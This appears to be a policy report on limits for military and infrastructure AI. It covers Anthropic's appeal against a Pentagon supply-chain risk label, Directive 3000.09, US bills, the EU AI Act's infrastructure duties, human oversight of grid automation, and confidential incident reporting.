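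Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Its main complaint, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, is that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

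The request still appears to be pending as of early December. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and contractors cannot use it in their work for the department. Contractors may still use it for other customers, and the ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using it. It is less clear whether a contractor may run its accounts or personnel records on software that contains Claude, a question National Law Review raises. The publication expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

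### What a contract cannot do

A supplier's limits apply only to its own customers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic had no say in that agreement's safeguards, which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. If every other leading developer accepts "all lawful uses", one company's refusal changes which model the military uses for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but may not prevent those uses.

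A supplier also cannot check whether the military is keeping its word on a classified network. Anthropic's lack of access disproved the Pentagon's fear of remote interference, but it also made the company's red lines almost impossible to police. Lin found that the two limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military's version records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. If an officer had used Claude to compile files on thousands of Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

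A limit would be more effective if it were trained into the model, because the model would then refuse even when nobody from the company is watching. But MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as saying that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contracts this way, and the majority treated that as the risk. A Pentagon supplier may now have to either rely on a promise it cannot check or build in a technical limit that could get it excluded.

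Contracts also end, and a company can change its terms under commercial pressure or new leadership. A law against the same uses would outlast any single contract and apply to every supplier and to software the military writes itself. Officials with security clearances could investigate violations.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already sets rules for autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An officer can meet this standard by setting suitable limits in advance, without approving each strike.

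Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is therefore one of the three officials who must approve the start of development.

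The reviewers consider whether the weapon will work in realistic conditions and whether it will stay within the time and area its commander sets, or stop and request instructions if it can't. Lawyers must also review the weapon. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive. Until the end of 2029, a separate law requires reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

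This is a serious process, and it addresses part of Anthropic's concern about reliability. But the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It also covers only weapons, and a program that reads intelligence and suggests targets to an officer usually isn't one. The directive doesn't address surveillance of Americans.

The review might have been the basis for a compromise. The contract could have allowed Claude in an autonomous weapon only after the weapon had passed the senior review without a waiver. It could also have let Anthropic submit its own test results to the reviewers. Anthropic would have had no veto, but officials would have known about its warnings if they chose to overrule them.

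### Bills in Congress

The dispute prompted several senators to propose putting similar limits into law. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes the Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act, which the Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island announced in June. It would require human oversight of AI-enabled weapons and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". It would also ban lethal autonomous force, AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and the use of military AI for mass surveillance inside the United States.

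| | Anthropic's terms | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Military users of Claude | The Defense Department | The Defense Department |
| Autonomous weapons | Not with Claude | Allowed, usually after senior review | Human oversight and override until AI is reliable enough; no lethal autonomous force |
| Mass surveillance | Not of Americans | Not covered | Not of anyone inside the United States |
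| Who could relax it | Anthropic | The Pentagon, by waiver or revision | Congress, or whoever judges reliability |

The reliability threshold resembles Anthropic's reasoning, since the company also based its objection on what current models can do. The threshold is therefore a weaker commitment than a permanent red line. Its effect would depend heavily on who measured reliability and under what conditions. If the Pentagon set the threshold itself, it could end the duty by declaring a weapon reliable enough.

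The surveillance ban would cover people inside the United States, whereas Anthropic's limit refers to "Americans". The ban would therefore protect a foreign student in Chicago, whom Anthropic's limit might leave out, but not an American living in Paris.

Two other Democratic senators, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, had already introduced similar bills by then. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Suppliers cannot see how the military uses their models. Incident reports could help with this, but only if the military had to report incidents too, because Anthropic cannot report misuse of Claude that it cannot observe.

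Congress makes much of its military policy through the annual defence bill, so any of these limits would have the best chance of passing as part of it. A president would also find it harder to veto a limit in that bill, because the bill authorises military pay and weapons programmes.

### Why general AI laws leave the gap open

General AI laws usually exempt armed forces. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. A company could therefore supply a European army with software that picks out human targets and not have to meet any of the Act's requirements for testing, record-keeping or human oversight.

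The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a police force adopted the same software to find suspects in a crowd, the Act would apply to that use. The Act's rules for general-purpose models also still apply to a model like Claude when its developer sells it to civilians in Europe. Those rules might require the developer to assess the risk of losing control of the model, but they do not govern how an army uses it.

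EU lawmakers gave two main reasons for the exemption: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international humanitarian law is a better framework for military AI. The second reason is fair for rules about attacks, since a product safety regulator has no experience judging whether a strike was proportionate. But humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, so it does little to protect people whom an intelligence agency watches at home in peacetime. It also does not give a civilian regulator the right to see test results.

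The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights also leaves out national defence. American states cannot regulate how the federal government runs its armed forces, and California's SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. If the Pentagon lawfully used a model in an autonomous weapon, the developer would not have to treat the resulting danger as a catastrophic risk in its reports to the state.

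## AI in control of power, water and transport under European and American rules

General AI laws mostly leave out armed forces, but the EU's AI Act covers civilian infrastructure. From December 2027, companies will have to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight when certain AI systems protect electricity, water, gas, heating or road traffic. Neither the EU nor the United States bans AI from running these services. The most detailed American rules are voluntary. Montana has a binding law, but it requires very little, and two stronger bills stalled in California in 2026.

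All these rules apply to organisations that use AI to operate infrastructure. Using AI to attack infrastructure is mainly a matter for criminal law and cybersecurity. The two problems overlap when an operator installs AI, because an attacker may be able to cause harm by feeding the software false data or instructions.

### Four degrees of control over a power grid

Grid control room staff must balance supply and demand from second to second without overloading any line. AI can take over this work gradually.

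In its lightest use, AI forecasts the next day's electricity demand, and people use the forecast to decide which power stations should run. If demand reaches 40,000 megawatts (MW) and the forecast was 2% too low, the grid is about 800 MW short, which its reserves can normally cover.

Advisory software also recommends an action. It might detect that a power line is close to overheating and suggest moving 300 MW of generation from one region to another. An operator checks the suggestion against her own instruments and accepts or rejects it.

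In supervised switching, the software sends commands to circuit breakers, generators and batteries while an operator watches. She can stop it if she notices a problem in time. In unsupervised switching, nobody can usefully intervene, either because the system has no override or because it acts too fast for an override to help.

A utility can slip from supervised to unsupervised switching without changing any code. It could halve the night shift, or stop practising manual operation until its staff could no longer run the grid without the software. An inspector who read only the software's documentation would miss the change.

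Some machine learning models already control equipment directly, on a small scale. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers computers that control physical equipment. According to this guidance, some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Large language models (LLMs) mostly run on office networks and work with exported data.

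### What automation does to the people watching it

An override is only useful if the person in charge of it knows that something is wrong. In the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy did not know. According to the 2004 final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the utility's alarm software stopped working without warning shortly after 2.14 p.m., and the operators took the silence to mean that all was well. Over the next hour and a half, three major lines sagged into trees and shut down, and the operators did not act on phone calls from outsiders who had noticed trouble.

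A fourth line disconnected just before 4.06 p.m. By 4.13 the failure had spread through parts of eight states and Ontario, and more than 500 generating units had shut down. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand could have prevented the spread. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW, about 40 times as much.

Automatic protection helped the failure spread. Relays are devices that disconnect a line when their measurements suggest a fault. The fourth line had no short circuit, but its relay reacted to heavy current and low voltage as if there were one. Other relays then disconnected their own lines and generators, which put more strain on the rest.

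The blackout is good evidence about human supervision, because an AI system that missed a problem could leave its operators just as unaware as the alarm software did. It does not show how often AI fails, since the alarm software was an ordinary program.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, found a similar weakness in a controlled study. Students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded about 59% of the time, while those with only the instruments responded to the same events about 97% of the time. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Trained grid operators might do better, but experienced pilots made the same kinds of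 mistake in related experiments.

CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the system fails. False alarms make this worse because they distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

### Why nobody can approve every action

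The main objection to a general rule requiring human approval is that some equipment has to act faster than a person can. When a high-voltage line short-circuits, the relay and circuit breaker typically disconnect it within about a tenth of a second, which is less time than a person needs just to react to a flashing light.

The loss of a large power station leaves a little more time. A European grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and the frequency falls when supply drops below demand. At first, it falls at roughly this rate:

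fall in Hz per second = (share of supply lost × 50) ÷ (2 × H)

H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines could meet the whole demand. If H is 4 and the grid loses 10% of its supply, the frequency falls from 50 Hz at 0.625 Hz a second. Continental European grids start cutting off customers automatically at about 49 Hz, which this grid would reach in 1.6 seconds. Wind and solar farms usually store little energy this way, so H falls as they replace spinning generators. With an H of 2, the grid would reach 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds. In practice, other generators and batteries would slow the fall, but control-room staff would still hardly have time to discuss a response.

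The objection is therefore right about protection systems, but it only supports fast automation. Most of the fast devices on today's grids follow fixed rules that engineers can test in advance, and the need for speed does not establish that a system that has learned its behaviour from data should do the same job. CISA and its partners point out that AI systems may themselves be too slow for equipment with strict timing requirements.

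Many other decisions leave plenty of time for human approval. Water takes hours to travel from a treatment works to most homes, so an engineer can usually approve a change in the chlorine dose before the affected water reaches them. Most maintenance decisions and many decisions about where to generate power can wait for approval too.

The number of actions can be as much of a problem as their speed. Software that adjusts 200 devices every five minutes makes 2,400 adjustments an hour, so an operator who had to approve each one would have 1.5 seconds to do it.

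### Limits on what the software can do

An operator can instead limit what the software can do. Since the nineteenth century, railways have used interlocking equipment to prevent signallers from setting routes that would bring trains into conflict. An AI dispatcher could decide which train goes first, and a bad decision would cause delays, but the interlocking would still block a conflicting route.

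Google and its AI company DeepMind used the same principle when they let an AI system control the cooling of several data centres. They announced this in 2018, two years after introducing a version that only made recommendations. Every five minutes the system chose new settings, and a separate local control system checked them against the operators' limits before applying them. Staff could take back control at any time, returning the site to its ordinary rules. The companies reported average energy savings of about 30%. They deliberately limited the system to a narrow operating range, which made the savings smaller than they could have been.

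A data centre is a favourable case because it heats up slowly enough for staff to respond, and a failure there rarely spreads to a whole region. The example still shows that an AI system can be useful within limits it cannot change.

The operator needs to limit the total change that software can make across all the devices that depend on it, as well as each individual action. Software allowed to shift 100 MW a minute could shift 6,000 MW in an hour. One program controlling 100,000 car chargers of 10 kW each could switch off 1,000 MW at once without exceeding the limit on any single charger.

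### Where a red line could sit

Banning AI from forecasting or giving advice would prevent little harm, because people still make the decisions and can use other information. A rule that a person must approve every action would allow AI to give advice but not to switch equipment itself under human supervision. That rule would suit a waterworks, but on a grid it would either cause dangerous delays or leave people 1.5 seconds for each approval.

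The boundary between supervised and unsupervised switching is a better place for a red line. The rule might forbid operators to let a machine-learning system control equipment whose failure could spread, unless separate protection can block the AI's dangerous commands and trained staff can run the service without it. An inspector could test the protection by sending a forbidden command on a test installation, and test the staff by asking them to switch off the AI during a quiet period and run the service for an hour.

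The term "machine-learning" matters because CISA and its partners also count as AI some systems that do not learn, including some simple if-then programs in industrial controllers and some conventional safety systems. A ban on all unsupervised AI under that definition could outlaw equipment that protects the grid today.

The agencies suggest a stricter limit for LLMs, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This limit is the closest the guidance comes to a red line, though it is not binding. LLMs can invent plausible but false information. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs, and passing a test once is weak evidence that a model is reliable.

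### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act treats some infrastructure AI as "high-risk", so companies may use it if they meet certain duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the Act's list of bans in July to cover AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, but added nothing on infrastructure.

The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). On the Commission's reading, an AI system is high-risk under the infrastructure heading only if it meets three conditions:

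- Its intended use is as a "safety component".
- That use concerns the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- Its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a national government has designated under a separate EU directive.

Under the third condition, the same software can be high-risk at one water company and unregulated at a neighbouring one. A utility does not have to tell its supplier that it is a critical entity, but it can require a compliant system in its purchasing documents.

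The European Commission reads "safety component" narrowly. In the draft examples on its *Critical Infrastructure* page, AI systems that adjust traffic lights and AI pressure sensors in drinking-water networks are high-risk, but systems that forecast electricity demand or only analyse traffic flow are not. Tools used only for cybersecurity are also excluded.

Some of the electricity examples are hard to tell apart. Software that detects anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them so that an operator can check them. One program in a control room could easily do both.

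The Commission also excludes software that warns of a coming outage, partly because a false warning would not itself cause one. That is true, but a missing warning can lead to an outage. Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms and did not look for the problem by other means.

None of the published electricity examples involves AI that switches equipment itself. The traffic-light example suggests that such a system would count as a safety component, but a supplier might describe it as a way to cut costs. Under the July amendment, systems meant only for optimisation, efficiency or automation have no "safety function", and the supplier determines what its product is for. However, the amended definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people or property, which should include software that can black out a city. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines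 on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether such systems count.

### The European duties

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and reduce them, test the system's accuracy and security, and make the system record events automatically. Providers of infrastructure systems certify their own compliance, because among the uses on this list, the Act calls for outside assessors only for biometric systems. If the provider builds on another company's general-purpose model, the EU's separate code of practice may apply to that model's developer.

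The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, overrule its output and stop it in a safe state. The utility must assign this oversight to trained people with the authority to carry it out, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A company that violates these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

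The Act does not require a person to approve each action, so supervised switching is lawful. Unsupervised switching is hard to reconcile with the duty of oversight, so the Act comes close to prohibiting it. But the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a stop button is pointless on a system that finishes its work in a fifth of a second.

Providers of most other high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses must register them in an EU database, much of which the public can read. Providers of infrastructure systems register them only at national level, and the Act does not require governments to publish those entries. This is probably for security, because a public list would show attackers which products protect which services. Software that does not count as a safety component does not have to be registered, so the authorities may not know how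 many control rooms rely on AI for advice.

### Incidents and the new timetable

Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" (DLA Piper, 2025). Providers must report such a disruption within two days of becoming aware of it, compared with 15 days for most other serious incidents.

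The word "irreversible" could exclude most blackouts, because the power comes back. A long blackout would probably still qualify because of deaths or serious property damage. A near miss would not, even if an operator stopped the AI one minute before it overloaded a line. Critical entities must also tell their government within 24 hours about incidents that significantly disrupt an essential service, whatever the cause, but this separate duty does not reliably cover near misses either.

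The infrastructure duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The incident rules for these systems are effectively on hold too, since no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

Systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The exemption covers a type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units later without meeting the new requirements. A private utility could install such a system in 2029 and run it for years without the duties applying.

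How much this exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant change. AI systems usually need retraining as conditions change, and the amendment does not settle whether retraining on new data counts as a design change. If it does, most exempt systems will probably come under the Act within a few years. If not, suppliers have a good reason to launch systems early and change them as little as possible.

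### American guidance and state laws

CISA and its partners give more practical advice than the AI Act does, though all of it is voluntary. They want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to decide in advance when the equipment should return to conventional automation or manual control. Where possible, the AI should receive data sent out of the control network instead of having permanent access to that network. Logs should let investigators distinguish the AI's actions from those of staff or other machines.

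Some American rules bind operators whether or not they use AI. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards mandatory for the high-voltage grid, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day. A grid company could not excuse a violation by blaming its software. But these standards do not cover water or traffic, and they set no general limit on how much control a company may give to AI.

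Montana passed the Right to Compute Act in 2025, mainly to restrict government regulation of computing. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires anyone who lets a critical AI system control critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The operator must write this policy "after deploying the system", so the AI may already be controlling the infrastructure before the policy exists. The provision does not require the operator to send the policy to anyone, and it accepts a plan the operator has prepared under federal rules.

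It is also unclear which systems the law covers. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limits the law to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but does not define the term. In other states' AI laws, it usually refers to decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a job or a loan, so a court might find that opening a valve does not qualify.

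The original bill, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212*, was much closer to a red line. It would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback plan and review it every year. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill.

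In California, Senator Jerry McNerney proposed requiring a person to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve its actions before it carries them out. The state senate passed his bill, SB 833, by 37 votes to none, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). The bill applied only to state agencies, so it would have covered the state's canals and highways but not private electricity companies.

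CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) addressed the problem of speed by letting an agency's oversight staff review the AI's actions periodically if they decided that prior approval would substantially disrupt the system. This exception is sensible for a protection relay, but the bill did not limit it to fast systems or require any bounds on what the AI could do between reviews. An agency that found approvals inconvenient could have moved to unsupervised switching because its own employee decided that the exception applied.

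An Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, and it died with the legislative session. McNerney had also introduced SB 1011, which would have required human oversight when electricity and gas utilities used AI (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026). It passed a Senate committee by five votes to two, but McNerney had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

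| Measure | Binding? | Who must comply | Rule on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | Providers and designated critical entities | People must be able to oversee and stop the system |
| CISA guidance | No | Nobody | Limit AI control without a person involved; keep a fallback |
| Montana's 2025 law | Yes | Operators whose AI makes a "consequential decision" | None; a risk policy is enough |
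| California's SB 833 | No, it failed | State agencies | Approval before each action, or periodic review |

### What public disclosure can give away

Detailed public reports on infrastructure AI could help attackers. CISA and its partners describe network diagrams, equipment lists and safety information as highly valuable to attackers, partly because such facts stay true for years. If a public register named the software at every waterworks, someone who found a flaw in one product would also have a list of targets. Publishing the software's limits could be worse, because an attacker could work out which false sensor readings would make it choose the most harmful setting it was allowed.

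Attackers do work to learn such details. Before cutting off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, hackers spent months inside the networks of three electricity companies, studying how the operators worked. They then opened the circuit breakers through the companies' own control systems. Staff restored power within hours by driving to the substations and switching the equipment by hand, which they still knew how to do.

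Secrecy can also cause blackouts, so grid operators need to know some software settings that need not be made public. In September 2016, storms damaged power lines in South Australia and caused a series of brief voltage dips. Several wind farms had protective software that cut their output after a set number of dips. Their output fell by 456 MW in less than seven seconds, the link to the neighbouring state overloaded and disconnected, and about 850,000 customers lost power. The Australian Energy Market Operator, which ran the grid, reported in 2017 that it had not known about this setting.

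### Reporting in confidence

A confidential system can give this kind of information to the people who need it, and aviation has a well-tested model. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States, and it removes the names before sharing what it learns. People are more willing to report because NASA cannot punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

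An earlier version of SB 833 would have required operators of infrastructure AI to report incidents. They would have had four hours to report an urgent continuing threat, 24 hours for a death or serious injury, 72 hours for a significant disruption and 14 days for anything else. Reportable events included any system failure in which staff had to step in to prevent harm, so the rules would have covered many of the near misses that the AI Act leaves out. The proposed fine was only $500 for each week of delay, or about $26,000 a year. Legislators later removed all the reporting requirements.

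A workable rule could combine that broad definition with NASA's protection for people who report. The regulator would receive the details, including the software version, the commands it sent, the limits in force and what the staff did. Other operators of the same product would get a warning that doesn't name the utility. CISA and its partners already recommend that suppliers tell their customers if they find that an AI product can give improper advice or act inappropriately. A law could make this compulsory, as it is for car manufacturers that discover a dangerous fault.

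Confidentiality can also protect a negligent utility, or a regulator that ignores the reports it receives. Each year the regulator could publish how many services let AI switch equipment, how often staff had to take over and how many utilities had failed a manual drill. It could add full accounts of individual incidents once the operators had fixed the fault. Attackers would not learn from this which valve to open, but residents and legislators could see whether staff were having to take over more often.
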